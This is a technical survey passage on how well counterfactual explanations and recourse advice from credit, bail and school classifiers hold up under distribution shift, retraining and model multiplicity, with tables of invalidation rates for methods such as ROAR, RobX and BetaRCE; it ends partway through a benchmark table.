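The derivation assumes that the search moves at right angles to a linear boundary and, once across, stops at each step with the same probability ρ. The distance l beyond the boundary has the exponential density ρ·exp(−ρ·l), with an average of 1/ρ. A parallel shift of the boundary by δ invalidates every explanation with l smaller than δ, so integrating the density from 0 to δ gives the formula. For features that change in whole steps, the result is 1 − (1 − ρ)^δ. If explanations overshoot the boundary by 0.5 on average, ρ is 2, so a shift of 0.1 invalidates 18% of them and a shift of 0.5 invalidates 63%.

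The constant stopping probability is hard to defend. Rawal and colleagues derive it from the fact that each step of the search depends only on the current position, not on the path so far. But the current position determines the distance to the boundary, and that distance determines when a search for the nearest valid point stops. An exact search ends on the boundary, where any positive δ invalidates every counterfactual. A method that always goes 0.5 past the boundary has the same average overshoot as in the example above. At a shift of 0.1, none of its counterfactuals become invalid, whereas the formula gives 18%, and once the shift exceeds 0.5, they all become invalid.

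This undermines the paper's conclusion that lenders can never guarantee their advice against distribution shifts. If a parallel shift has a known maximum size, a margin larger than that size guarantees the advice. If the shift has no limit, no margin is enough, but that is clear without the formula. The paper also extends the result to curved boundaries by treating them as many short straight pieces, and concludes that the formula gives the lowest possible invalidation. The extension relies on the same stopping rule, so a method with a reliable margin can achieve lower invalidation than the formula gives.

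The assumption that the boundaries are parallel matters just as much. If the boundary moves the other way, every explanation remains valid. If it rotates, no single δ applies to everyone. For example, when the coefficient of X1 falls to 0.6, the explanation at (−1, 1) needs another 0.25 on both features, the one at (−2, 2) needs another 0.5, and the one at (1, −1) needs nothing.

Upadhyay and colleagues assume instead that the recommended profile is like a random draw from normally distributed data. Before they simplify it, their expression for the probability of invalidation equals the fall in the share of such profiles that the model approves. That is a safe lower limit, but it is zero when the new model approves the same share of profiles as the old one, even if the approved profiles are different. In the rotation example, the approved share stays at one half, so the expression gives zero,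 although about 8% of the profiles the old rule approved fail under the new one.

### More shifts and more changed models

Later simulations use more than one model and one shift at a time. *Robust Bayesian Recourse* (2022) trains 100 future classifiers, each on new data plus 80% of the current data, and reports the fraction for which an explanation is valid. The result therefore depends less on chance in any single retraining. The change in the model is also gentler than in the experiment by Rawal and colleagues, where the second model never sees the old data. A lender might retrain either way, but the percentages from the two experiments are not comparable.

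*Distributionally Robust Recourse Action* (2023) uses 50 mean shifts and 50 covariance shifts (changes in how widely the features vary and how they vary together), with magnitudes increasing in steps of 0.1. It plots the resulting validity against L1 distance. The paper's method relies on estimates of the centre and spread of future models, which the experimenters obtain by training 100 logistic classifiers. A real lender has no such sample of its future models, so the simulation shows how well the method works when those estimates are well informed.

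Some papers reuse earlier simulation designs. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) follows Upadhyay and colleagues in changing the mean and variance of simulated data, and measures validity for a model trained on the shifted data. Reusing a design makes papers easier to compare, but its peculiarities, such as two groups that barely overlap, can affect the later comparisons too.

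In all these experiments, the model changes once, or in separate trials that each start from the same base model. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, instead simulate streams of data in which the rule drifts and the model keeps updating. Explanations made at the start quickly lost validity. The researchers warn that this can also happen to robust explanations, which were not designed for continuous drift. A margin that covers one shift soon becomes too small if the boundary keeps moving in the same direction. In the rotation example, the extra 0.25 keeps the advice valid only until the coefficient falls below 0.6.

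Kostrzewa and colleagues propose repairing explanations as the model changes. In their simulations, this kept the explanations valid with less work than repeatedly generating new ones. But a repaired explanation gives an applicant new advice. Someone who has spent months following the first version would have to hear about the change in time, and might have to do more than the lender originally asked.

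## What happens when real data shift?

With real data, nobody chooses how large the shift is or what form it takes. Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, warned that retraining can defeat people who have done everything the advice asked of them. Rawal and colleagues measured how often this happens, in what they believed was the first attempt to do so. Their design has six steps:

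1. Take a first dataset.
2. Train the base model on it.
3. Generate explanations for the cases that the base model refuses.
4. Take a second dataset, from a later year, another place or a corrected version of the records.
5. Train the changed model on it, using the same type of model and the same settings.
6. Count the explanations that the changed model refuses.

Rawal and colleagues keep the settings the same so that any difference between the two models comes from the data. This works only partly, because training a neural network or a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) involves random choices, and even two samples from the same year would produce slightly different models. The experiment has no control run in which both samples come from the same source, so its percentages combine the effects of the shift and of ordinary retraining.

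### Bail, schools and credit

Only the bail data involve a shift over time. The records, which are not public, cover 8,395 cases from 1978 and 8,595 from 1980. The models predict bail decisions from features such as race, sex, age, time served and employment. Of these, a defendant could realistically try to change only employment. The school records describe 129 pupils in Jordan and 122 in Kuwait, and the models predict who passes. The credit data on German loan applicants come in two versions, from before and after coding errors were corrected, with 900 rows each.

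The table gives the share of explanations that stopped working, and the number tested, for the method of Wachter and colleagues:

| Model | Bail | Schools | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.3% of 5,601 | 66.0% of 47 | 3.9% of 154 |
| Random forest | 0.7% of 5,196 | 76.5% of 17 | 36.8% of 258 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.5% of 5,187 | 57.1% of 14 | 23.7% of 253 |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% of 6,108 | 100% of 54 | 0% of 1 |
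| Small neural network | 91.4% of 4,955 | 50% of 2 | undefined |
| Large neural network | 0.1% of 763 | 30.3% of 33 | 0% of 57 |

On the bail data, almost every explanation for logistic regression failed, while almost every explanation for the random forest survived, although both kinds of model were accurate. The logistic regression from 1978 was right in 94% of cases and still right in 94% of the 1980 cases, so monitoring its accuracy would not have revealed that its explanations had failed.

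The later logistic regression was more lenient towards the real defendants than the earlier one. The 1978 model refused at least 5,601 of the 1978 cases, of which 5,203 had the unfavourable label. The 1980 model was 98% accurate on the same records, so it can have refused at most about 5,400 of them. Yet it rejected nearly all of the advice. This is possible because accuracy is measured on real cases, whereas explanations tend to lie close to the boundary, where there may be few real cases to fix its position. Rawal and colleagues do not explain why the forest did so much better. It may be because a forest's score changes in jumps, so a search may land some way past the boundary.

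Forests are not safe in general, since the order was reversed on the credit data. The large neural network's 0.1% on the bail data also covers only the 763 people for whom the method found explanations. The network was 99% accurate, so it must have refused about 5,200 people. The other 85% received no advice, and they may have been the harder cases.

The full results, which also cover the method of Ustun and colleagues and a method based on a causal model, contain eight undefined entries, where a method returned no explanations. These seem to have two causes. For the four school models mentioned earlier, the method of Wachter and colleagues did find explanations, so some pupils had been refused and the method of Ustun and colleagues failed to find explanations for them. On the credit data, no method found any explanations for the small neural network. Its accuracy was about 70%, the same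 as a model that approved everyone, so it probably refused nobody.

Some of the defined entries are hardly more informative. For the support vector machine on the credit data, invalidation was 100% with the method of Ustun and colleagues and 0% with that of Wachter and colleagues, but each percentage is based on a single explanation. Rawal and colleagues present this contrast as evidence that invalidation does not depend on a specific method or type of model.

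### How ROAR works

Upadhyay and colleagues designed ROAR in response to these results. The method looks for advice that still works after the most harmful change to the model within a stated range. In symbols, it solves

minimise over x″: max over δ in Δ of [ loss(M_δ(x″), 1) + λ · c(x, x″) ].

Here x is the applicant's data, x″ is the recommended profile, and c is the cost of moving from x to x″. Δ is the set of allowed changes to the model's parameters, M_δ is the model after the change δ, and 1 stands for approval. The search starts at x. It repeatedly finds the allowed change that most increases the loss at the current x″, then moves x″ a small step in the direction that best reduces the combined loss and cost under that change. It stops when further steps bring no improvement.

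The rule from the simulations, X0 + X1 ≥ 0, gives a refused case at (−2, 0) a score of −2. If each weight may change by up to 0.1, the most harmful change raises the weight of X0 to 1.1 and lowers the score to −2.2. ROAR takes a small step that raises both features. X1 is now positive, so the most harmful change also lowers its weight to 0.9, and ROAR uses both changed weights to choose its next step. The nearest point that passes under the worst allowed change is about (−0.80, 0.98). This robust point is 1.55 away from the refused case, 9% further than the nearest point on the original boundary, which is 1.41 away. How close ROAR comes to the robust point depends on λ. The extra distance protects only against changes within the stated range, so the advice would fail if the weight of X1 fell to 0.6, as in the earlier example.

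If each weight in a linear model can change by at most 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.1 times the sum of the absolute feature values. Upadhyay and colleagues scale continuous features to an average of zero, so a recommended profile far from the average needs a larger margin than one close to it. For non-linear models, they use a tool called LIME to fit a linear approximation around the applicant, then apply ROAR to that approximation. The advice then protects against changes in the approximation, which may differ from changes in the model itself.

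The paper also proves an upper limit on the extra distance, but the limit is too loose to be useful. At any confidence level above about 87%, it is larger than the greatest possible distance between two profiles.

### ROAR on real data

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on three datasets: the German credit data, 2,102 small-business loans approved in California between 1989 and 2012, and 649 pupils from two Portuguese schools. For the business loans, they trained the base model on data up to 2006 and the changed model on the whole period. For the pupils, they trained the base model on one school and the changed model on both. The results for logistic regression were:

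| Data | Method | Average L1 distance | Valid for base model | Valid for changed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Wachter and colleagues | 1.02 | 100% | 54% |
| | Ustun and colleagues | 0.85 | 100% | 53% |
| | ROAR | 3.13 | 100% | 94% |
| Business loans | Wachter and colleagues | 3.57 | 100% | 31% |
| | Ustun and colleagues | 1.50 | 100% | 16% |
| | ROAR | 3.14 | 99% | 98% |
| Portuguese pupils | Wachter and colleagues | 8.37 | 98% | 29% |
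| | Ustun and colleagues | 5.29 | 100% | 43% |
| | ROAR | 10.88 | 100% | 67% |

ROAR did much better on the changed model in all three cases. On the credit data, its recommendations were three times as far away as those of Wachter and colleagues. On the business loans, they were slightly closer than those of Wachter and colleagues but twice as far away as those of Ustun and colleagues, whose method reached the approving side of the base model at a distance of only 1.50. The recommendations of Wachter and colleagues were therefore much farther away than necessary, so comparing ROAR only with them hides the distance that robustness added.

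MINT, a method that follows the causal links between features, kept 93% of its explanations valid on the credit data at a distance of 4.73. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that the causal links may explain this. Distance may explain it just as well, because MINT has no protection against model changes and its explanations required people to move more than four times as far as those from Wachter and colleagues' method.

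With a neural network, ROAR raised validity on the business loan data from 52% to 97% and increased the distance by 30%. On the pupil data, it raised validity from 48% to 97% and doubled the distance. On the credit data, only 78% of its explanations worked for the base model, and 72% for the changed one.

The business-loan result is the most striking in the table and the least trustworthy. The models were supposed to predict default, but their features included the date on which the lender declared the loan in default and the amount it wrote off, neither of which exists when a business applies for a loan. These features almost give away the outcome, which probably explains the models' 99 to 100% accuracy. The features also included the approval date and the fiscal year. Unless the search excluded all these columns, an explanation could require a smaller write-off or a loan from a different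 year. The 31% and the 98% may be correct as measurements, but they are little guide to the results for a model that a lender could use.

The period also includes the 2008 financial crisis. According to *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022), a lender might not want its old advice to stay valid after that kind of upheaval.

*RecourseBench* (2026) re-ran the ROAR experiments and reproduced 36 of 72 published figures to within 15%. Average validity mostly matched, but results for the learned cost function often did not, perhaps because that function is based on preferences that Upadhyay and colleagues assigned at random.

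### Weaknesses of the datasets

Both experiments use the German credit data, but their results differ greatly. For logistic regression and the method of Wachter and colleagues, Rawal and colleagues found that 4% of explanations failed after the correction, while Upadhyay and colleagues found that 46% did. The data, type of model and method have the same names in both papers, but Upadhyay and colleagues used only four features: the loan's duration, its amount, the applicant's age, and a combined code for sex and marital status. Their failure rate also varied widely between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Neither number is a reliable estimate of how often explanations fail after a correction in general.

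The models are also weak. With those four features, they were right about 70% of the time, no better than approving everyone. The corrected data also cover the same applicants as the original data. One random forest in the experiment by Rawal and colleagues was 65% accurate in cross-validation (tests on applicants left out of training) but 92% accurate on the corrected data, presumably because it had been trained on those applicants and their outcomes.

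A school in Jordan has no obvious reason to replace its model with one trained in Kuwait, so the school data only stand in for a change that might happen in practice. The samples are also small, with 129 pupils in one country and 122 in the other, so the two models would probably differ noticeably even without any real difference between the countries.

Each dataset in both papers also has only one shift. Testing thousands of bail explanations against a single later model shows precisely how well they hold up under that model, but not under the next one. Upadhyay and colleagues trained five pairs of models per dataset, but the pairs share most of their training data and all involve the same shift.

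Two other datasets common in this literature, Adult and COMPAS, have no dated versions in the usual experiments and have well-known faults. Adult comes from a 1994 US census survey, and its label is whether someone earned more than $50,000, a threshold that inflation has since made much easier to meet. Researchers often treat it as a lending dataset, although it contains no loans. COMPAS records new arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. It also leaves little room for advice, and in one version a defendant could act on only one feature.

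### Tests over calendar time

A larger test in *RoCourseNet*, on 449,152 US business loans from 1994 to 2009, had less alarming results. The paper trained a separate model for each of the 16 years and checked each year's explanations against the other 15 models. With the method of Wachter and colleagues, 94.2% of explanations were valid for their own year's model and 88.5% for the others. For ROAR, the figures were 93.4% and 91.8%, at a distance only 3% greater. For CounterNet, which trains the model and the explanation generator together without protecting against shifts, they were 96.4% and 63.9%.

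Half of these comparisons run backwards in time, for example by testing advice from 2009 on a model from 1994. The average therefore doesn't estimate how long advice stays valid, or show whether validity falls as the gap between the years grows. The paper's proposed method scored highest, at 96.9%, but it trains its own predictive models, so its explanations and ROAR's were tested on different changed models.

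How the changed model is trained also matters. *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (2024) includes two datasets with real shifts, but it creates the changed model by training the base model further on the new data, typically for 20 more passes. This model is probably closer to the base model than one trained from scratch would be, which makes the test easier.

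In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) consider a case in which the model stays the same but people's circumstances change. In the loan example from the first section, the advice to earn £5,000 more assumes that the applicant's income would otherwise stay at £50,000. If her income falls to £48,000 before she gets the raise, the raise brings it only to £53,000 and the same model refuses her again. Asking for new advice may not help, since that advice also takes time to carry out.

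They prove that for any fixed safety margin, some combination of trend and delay makes it fail. They instead forecast the person's situation when the action takes effect and look for advice that works across the forecast range. They tested this on versions of Adult, COMPAS and a loan dataset with artificial trends added. On the loan data, a non-causal method's validity fell from 92% at time step 50 to 13% at step 100. The forecasting method's validity fell from 82% to 72%, though with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points over ten runs. On COMPAS, its estimate of the trend was too low and its validity ended at 78%, below the 87% of a causal method that did not account for time.

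Because these are simulations, though built on real tables, they show that drift can ruin advice but not how fast it does so in practice. The same limit applies to the drifting data streams of Kostrzewa and colleagues, where the validity of explanations from the robust method RobX fell to 29% in one case and stayed at 100% in another. De Toni and colleagues say that the data for a full test are unavailable or hard to obtain. Banks hold records of people who reapplied after being refused, but these records are usually proprietary.

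A partial test is already possible with public data. *ShapShift* (2026) uses Folktables, a collection of US census data that covers 50 states and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018. This gives 255 populations for each of five prediction tasks. One task asks the same $50,000 income question as Adult, and *Explanation Shift* (2023) describes it as a comparable replacement for that dataset. Researchers could generate explanations from the 2014 data and check them against models from each of the next four years, in every state. The survey doesn't follow individuals, so this test could show how long the advice stays valid but not whether anyone managed to carry it out.

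Historical records also leave out the effect of the advice itself. If a bank tells refused applicants to open a savings account, and many do so without becoming more likely to repay, the next model will learn to give savings accounts less weight. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) defines a standard for this situation. The updated model must still accept everyone the original model would have accepted after they followed the advice, no matter how much of the new training data they make up. Ceccon and Radanović (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, add competition for a limited number of favourable decisions and design advice to last for a chosen period while other applicants adapt too. They tested their method only in simulation.

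## Do explanations survive retraining on nearly the same data?

The tests with real data could not separate the effects of a change in the world from those of retraining. Several experiments measure the effect of retraining alone by keeping the training data identical or almost identical, and in some of them most of the advice still fails.

### Equally accurate models can disagree

Model multiplicity, described in the first section, is common. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that models with almost the same accuracy often rely on different features, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect.

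Two models can be equally accurate but wrong about different people. When there are only two possible decisions, the models disagree about a person whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The HELOC network in the first section was right in 72.8% of cases. Two networks with that accuracy would agree on every applicant if they made the same mistakes, but would disagree on 54% of applicants if their mistakes never overlapped.

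This disagreement is more likely to affect applicants who follow advice than ordinary applicants. Suppose savings have always risen in step with income. One model can rely only on income and another only on savings, and both will classify past applicants equally well. Someone who follows advice to raise only her income no longer fits the old pattern, so the first model approves her and the second rejects her.

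Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, tested how well counterfactual explanations transfer between models with similar error rates. On the Give Me Some Credit and HELOC datasets, they trained linear models and random forests with many different settings and kept those whose error rate was within 0.05 of the original model's. They counted how many of the original model's explanations still worked on these alternatives. Two of the three methods look for the smallest change. The third uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses cases and reconstructs them, to stay close to real applicants. Its explanations transferred best in almost every comparison but required larger changes.

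One refused applicant had paid 30 to 59 days late three times and more than 90 days late four times. The method of Ustun and colleagues, one of the two that look for the smallest change, recommended reducing the payments 30 to 59 days late from three to two and increasing those 60 to 89 days late from zero to two. This change reversed the model's decision, presumably because of an oddity in its weights, but there is no reason to expect the same result from another model. The autoencoder recommended no late payments at all and a slightly higher income.

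### New random starts and single missing records

The training of a neural network starts from random weights. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, trained a base network on each of six datasets and generated explanations for it. They then trained 100 more networks from new random weights, and another 100 from the original starting weights but with one training record removed. The table shows the average share of explanations that the retrained networks rejected, for a method that minimises straight-line distance ("nearest") and for the autoencoder method:

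| Data | Nearest, one record removed | Nearest, new start | Autoencoder, one record removed | Autoencoder, new start | Autoencoder coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 36% | 56% | 20% | 35% | 38% |
| Taiwanese credit | 27% | 72% | 2% | 20% | 14% |
| HELOC | 55% | 61% | 5% | 15% | 76% |
| Epileptic seizures | 64% | 77% | 16% | 11% | 100% |
| Fetal heart traces | 48% | 49% | 0% | 6% | 87% |
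| Warfarin dose | 35% | 30% | 2% | 1% | 72% |

The HELOC networks were trained on 7,844 records, so one missing record should make little difference to the average applicant. But the nearest explanations lie next to the boundary, and training can probably amplify a small initial difference.

The autoencoder's explanations survived retraining much more often, but it sometimes produced explanations for only a small share of applicants. On the Taiwanese data it answered only 14% of requests, so we can learn little about the other applicants from its low failure rate. Its explanations were also much farther from the original inputs, at an average distance of 1.35 on HELOC compared with 0.11 for the nearest explanations. Black and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the retrained networks, so some of the disagreement may come from networks that were worse overall.

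Models built from decision trees have the same problem. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* describes a test on German credit data with XGBoost, a widely used program that builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. After the researchers removed one record and retrained the model, about 73% of the explanations from two distance-minimising methods were still valid, compared with 92.5% when the explanation was the nearest approved case in the data.

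Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022), in *Don't Explain Noise*, trained two random forests of 100 trees on identical records, so that only the random choices made during training differed. They computed the exact nearest explanations for the first forest, 200 per dataset. Of these, 92% remained valid for the second forest on COMPAS, 35% on German credit and 17% on a dataset of spam emails.

A forest's score is the share of its trees that vote for approval. At a point where each new tree is equally likely to vote either way, a new forest has about an even chance of approving, however many trees it contains. The search can lower that chance, because it looks for the closest point where the votes of one particular forest reach one half, and most new trees may vote to refuse there. This probably explains the results below 50%. Forests of 400 trees gave essentially the same results.

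### Deleting the most influential records

A lender may also have to delete people's records at their request under EU data protection law. Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to Be Forgotten*, studied how far a few such requests could undermine the advice given to everyone else. They used HELOC and the records of 21,790 US law students, whose first-year grades the models predicted. Anyone with a predicted score below the median needed recourse, and the explanations showed how to reach the median. The researchers then searched for the record whose removal did the most damage, deleted it and refitted the model, repeating this up to 14 times.

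For linear models, deleting five training points invalidated as many as 95% of the explanations, though the paper's abstract gives the number of deletions as two. For a mathematical approximation of very wide neural networks, it took about nine deletions to invalidate that many. Deleting points at random invalidated far fewer explanations.

In linear regression, removing record i changes the list of weights by

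(XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵢ · rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ),

where X is the table of training data, xᵢ the features in the record, rᵢ the model's error on it and hᵢ its leverage, a measure of how unusual the features are. The most damaging deletions therefore tend to involve unusual people whose outcomes the model predicts badly. The formula also provides a guarantee. A single deletion can change the score at x′ by at most the length of x′ (as a list of numbers) multiplied by the length of the largest weight change. Advice with a larger margin than this survives the deletion of any one record.

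A tiny drop in all the predictions could account for the 95% invalidation rate, because the explanations are designed to reach only the target score itself. The drift from −8 to −8.1 in the loan example has a similar effect. The 95% is also a worst case. Ordinary deletion requests probably resemble the random deletions more closely, although people who ask for deletion aren't a random sample. Leaving the most influential records out of training from the start reduced invalidation by up to six percentage points.

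### Is a high score enough?

One remedy is to aim for a score well above the threshold. This works for a linear model, whose score rises at a constant rate with distance from the boundary, but it is less reliable for a neural network, where the rate varies. Suppose two profiles both score 2, which the logistic formula turns into a probability of 0.88. Near the first, the score falls by 0.5 for every £1,000 of income lost, so the boundary is about £4,000 away. Near the second, it falls by 10 for every £1,000, so the boundary is only about £200 away. A slight shift in the boundary could invalidate the second profile despite its high score.

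Black and colleagues argue that a stable explanation needs a high score and a flat neighbourhood. They measure steepness by the Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which a model's output changes within a region. They prove that if a lender retrains only the last layer of a network, this constant limits how much the network's average slope can change. The theorem supports the idea only loosely, because it concerns slopes rather than decisions and the limit stays above zero even when the last layer doesn't change.

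Their method, Stable Neighbor Search, starts from an existing explanation and looks within a fixed distance for a point with a high score and low steepness. Because steepness is expensive to optimise directly, the final version maximises

∫₀¹ σ(t · x′) dt,

where σ is the model's probability of the desired decision. This is the average probability along a straight line from zero to x′. When applied to the nearest explanations in the table, the method reduced invalidation to zero on HELOC, the fetal heart traces and the warfarin data. The worst remaining result was 13%, on the seizure data with new random starts.

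The experiment doesn't show that flatness caused the improvement. The method also moves explanations farther away (from 0.11 to 1.71 on HELOC) and raises the score, and no compared method simply aimed for a higher score. The line's starting point, zero, is also arbitrary. It represents the average applicant in the German credit data but someone with the lowest value on every feature in HELOC, because the researchers scaled the two datasets differently.

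A counterfactual's distance from the applicant was, on its own, a poor guide to its stability. In a linear regression, distance accounted for 17% of the variation in invalidation on HELOC and 6% or less on the other datasets. Only the part of that distance beyond the decision boundary adds margin. In a network, going further past the boundary can even reduce the margin. If a network approves only incomes between £55,000 and £60,000, a counterfactual at £56,000 is £1,000 from the nearest boundary, but one at £59,500 is only £500 from it.

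A high score from a random forest is much better evidence that an explanation will survive retraining. The trees learn independently, so the share of trees in one forest that vote for approval estimates the probability that a new tree will do so. Forel and colleagues use this to calculate a safer threshold. For a new forest of 100 trees to have a 95% chance of approving, each tree needs about a 58% chance of voting for approval. With 400 trees, 54% is enough. In their tests, such thresholds gave robust explanations on every dataset except the spam emails, where they had to add a margin for error in the estimate.

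A neural network's score comes from one trained network, so it contains no comparable vote. Plausibility was no substitute for the higher threshold either. When Forel and colleagues required explanations to resemble real cases, the distance increased but the explanations still weren't robust. A plausible case can lie right next to the boundary. The autoencoder's better results may therefore be due as much to its larger distances as to plausibility.

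### Testing the neighbourhood with RobX

RobX, the method proposed in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, tests an explanation's surroundings as well. It draws random points around x′ from a bell curve and calculates

stability(x′) = mean(M) − standard deviation(M),

where M is the base model's probability of approval at those points. Suppose x′ has a probability of 0.95, but half of the points around it have 0.95 and the other half 0.45. The mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the stability is 0.45. A profile surrounded by probabilities of 0.80 has a stability of 0.80, even if its own probability is lower than 0.95.

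The search has four steps:

1. Take an explanation from any other method.
2. Calculate its stability, and stop if it reaches a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise, find the nearest approved training case that passes the same test.
4. Move the explanation a little towards that case and return to step 2.

RobX assumes that if one model gives similar scores to neighbouring cases, different models will give similar scores to the same case. This assumption is reasonable, but a retrained model may still put a boundary where the base model had none. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* objects that RobX also needs well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of cases with a predicted probability of 0.8 should have the favourable outcome. Users must also tune the threshold and neighbourhood size for each dataset. Forel and colleagues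 add that it is unclear how to draw random neighbours when features are categories or yes-or-no answers. The RobX paper proves a limit on the probability of invalidation, but only for the stable training case, and the search can stop before reaching that limit.

### Guarantees for every model in a box

*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* takes a stricter approach, replacing each model parameter with a range of values and checking whether the explanation would be invalid for any model within those ranges.

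In the loan example, let each of the three numbers in the formula change by up to 0.01. For an income of £60,000 and a loan of £10,000, the lowest possible score is

0.19 × 60 − 0.31 × 10 − 8.01 = 0.29,

so every model in the box approves. For an income of £55,000, the lowest score is −0.66. The method can therefore certify advice to earn about £58,500 or more.

For a neural network, the ranges have to pass through all the layers. The paper uses mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation technique, to find limits on the output. Its algorithm RNCE (robust nearest-neighbour counterfactual explanations) combines this test with a search for explanations close to real cases. ROAR also guards against a range of parameter changes, but its search is approximate and cannot certify that an explanation is robust.

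The certificate covers infinitely many models, including the worst one in the box. It doesn't show that the lender's next model will be in the box, and closeness in parameters is a poor guide to closeness in predictions. If the bank doubles every number in its formula, the score becomes

0.4 × income − 0.6 × loan amount − 16.

This model makes exactly the same decisions as the old one, but its constant has moved by 8, far outside the box. Lowering the income weight from 0.2 to 0.198 keeps the model well inside the box, but it now refuses the applicant who raised her income to £55,000.

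Swapping two units in the same layer of a neural network, along with their connections, changes many parameters but none of the predictions. Networks trained from different random starts can therefore have very different parameters even if they make similar decisions, so a small box may contain few of the networks in an experiment like that of Black and colleagues. The certificate is more relevant when a lender briefly continues training its existing model. It also requires the new model to have the same architecture.

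### How many successful draws are enough?

Checking every model in a box is demanding, so APΔS, a method by Marzari and colleagues, tests random changes to a network's parameters instead. The reasoning behind such a certificate is short. Suppose an explanation survives fewer than 99.5% of the possible changes. The chance that it survives n independent draws in a row is then less than 0.995ⁿ. To have 99.9% confidence of detecting such an explanation, this chance must be at most 0.1%:

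0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.001

n ≥ ln(0.001) / ln(0.995) ≈ 1,378.1.

Therefore, 1,379 successful draws are enough. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network, and each draw only changes the parameters, without retraining.

Such a certificate allows rare failures, unlike the interval method. If an applicant in the loan example earns £58,200, one corner of the box gives a score of −0.05, so the interval method can't certify the advice. But if each parameter is equally likely to take any value in its range, the advice survives about 99.6% of the changes. Even so, the advice would have less than a 1% chance of passing all 1,378 draws. To have even a 50% chance, an explanation must survive about 99.95% of changes, so the test is much stricter in practice than a 99.5% threshold.

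The calculation also assumes that the explanation was fixed before the draws. If a search keeps trying candidates until one passes, a bad candidate may pass by luck. If 1,000 candidates each have a 0.1% chance of passing by luck, and each is tested on fresh draws, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Such a search needs a correction or a final test with new draws.

### Asking retrained models

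BetaRCE, the method proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*, avoids the problem with parameters by sampling whole retrained models. The user states what may change, such as the random start, the training sample or the settings, and trains a number of models accordingly. BetaRCE then counts how many of them give the promised decision at x′. If a models approve and b refuse, it represents the uncertainty about the true survival probability by the distribution

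Beta(a + 0.5, b + 0.5).

It accepts the explanation if this distribution gives the required confidence that the survival probability is high enough, for example 95% confidence that the probability is at least 90%. Otherwise it moves the explanation and tests again.

Each ½ in the formula comes from the prior, which is what BetaRCE assumes before seeing any results. This prior gives more weight to survival probabilities near 0% and 100% than to those in between, which matters when there are few models. For a survival probability of 90% and a confidence of 95%, 18 approvals from 18 models are enough. The calculation with powers above would require 29, because 0.9²⁸ is still slightly more than 5%. A cautious lender might prefer the larger number.

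BetaRCE works with any type of model, and the lender can use the same retrained models for all applicants, which saves a lot of computation. But a search that repeatedly tests against the same few models may find a point that suits them better than it suits other retrained models. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of retraining the lender included. If the lender retrains on data from a different population, the calculated probability no longer applies.

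*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) presents CROCE, a method that accounts for retraining before it generates explanations. CROCE trains 40 models on random resamples of the data and averages their probabilities of approval for each training case. A generative model then learns what cases look like at each level of this average. To explain a refusal, CROCE searches for a nearby profile that is plausible among cases whose average is at least γ, a level the user chooses. Changing γ requires no further training.

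γ is a threshold on the models' average probability, although the researchers describe it as the minimum share of models that should agree. An average of 0.7 across 40 models can mean that all of them give 0.7 and approve, or that 28 give 1 and 12 give 0, in which case 30% refuse. A higher γ therefore makes the explanations more cautious, but its value isn't the share of models under which they survive.

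Kostrzewa and colleagues tested CROCE on models it had not used in training. These models were trained only on resamples of data that the base model had not seen, which made the test harder. With a neural network on HELOC, raising γ from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the share of models for which an explanation remained valid from 92.9% to 97.7%, while the average L1 distance rose from 2.2 to 3.2. The method has no formal guarantee, and it too depends on the 40 models being representative of future retraining.

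A lender could avoid much of this by honouring its old advice, as Wachter and colleagues suggested. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* argues against this because recording all past advice takes a lot of storage and honouring it could be unfair, since two almost identical applicants might receive different decisions if only one had received the old advice. Storage seems a minor problem for a bank, which keeps records of its applicants anyway, but the unfairness is a more serious objection.

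## Do results carry over from one kind of model change to another?

RobX, BetaRCE and APΔS all did well in their designers' own tests, but the designers also chose the changed models. RobX was tested on models retrained after small changes to the training data, ROAR on models retrained on data from later years or other places, and APΔS on a single retrained model per dataset. A score of 95% in one test isn't comparable with 95% in another. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore tested six robust methods and two simple baselines against the same changed models in a benchmark published in September 2026.

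### One set of explanations, eight kinds of change

The benchmark uses four datasets: HELOC, diabetes in women of Pima heritage, breast tumours (the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data) and wine ratings. For each dataset, the researchers trained five small neural networks that differed only in their random start, and treated each as a base model. Every method produced one explanation for each refused case, up to 250 cases per base model. The researchers then held these explanations fixed and tested them against 200 changed models per base model, 25 from each of eight families. The last column gives the share of ordinary test predictions that differ from the base model's, averaged over the datasets:

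| Family | Difference from the base model | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap retraining | Random resample of the training records, with repeats | 4.92% |
| Architecture | Number or width of layers | 4.69% |
| New random start | Starting weights only | 4.57% |
| Label update | Random flips of 1%, 5% or 10% of the training labels | 3.69% |
| Training settings | Optimiser, learning rate or penalty on large weights | 3.10% |
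| Added data | 25% to 100% of a reserved set of records | 2.18% |
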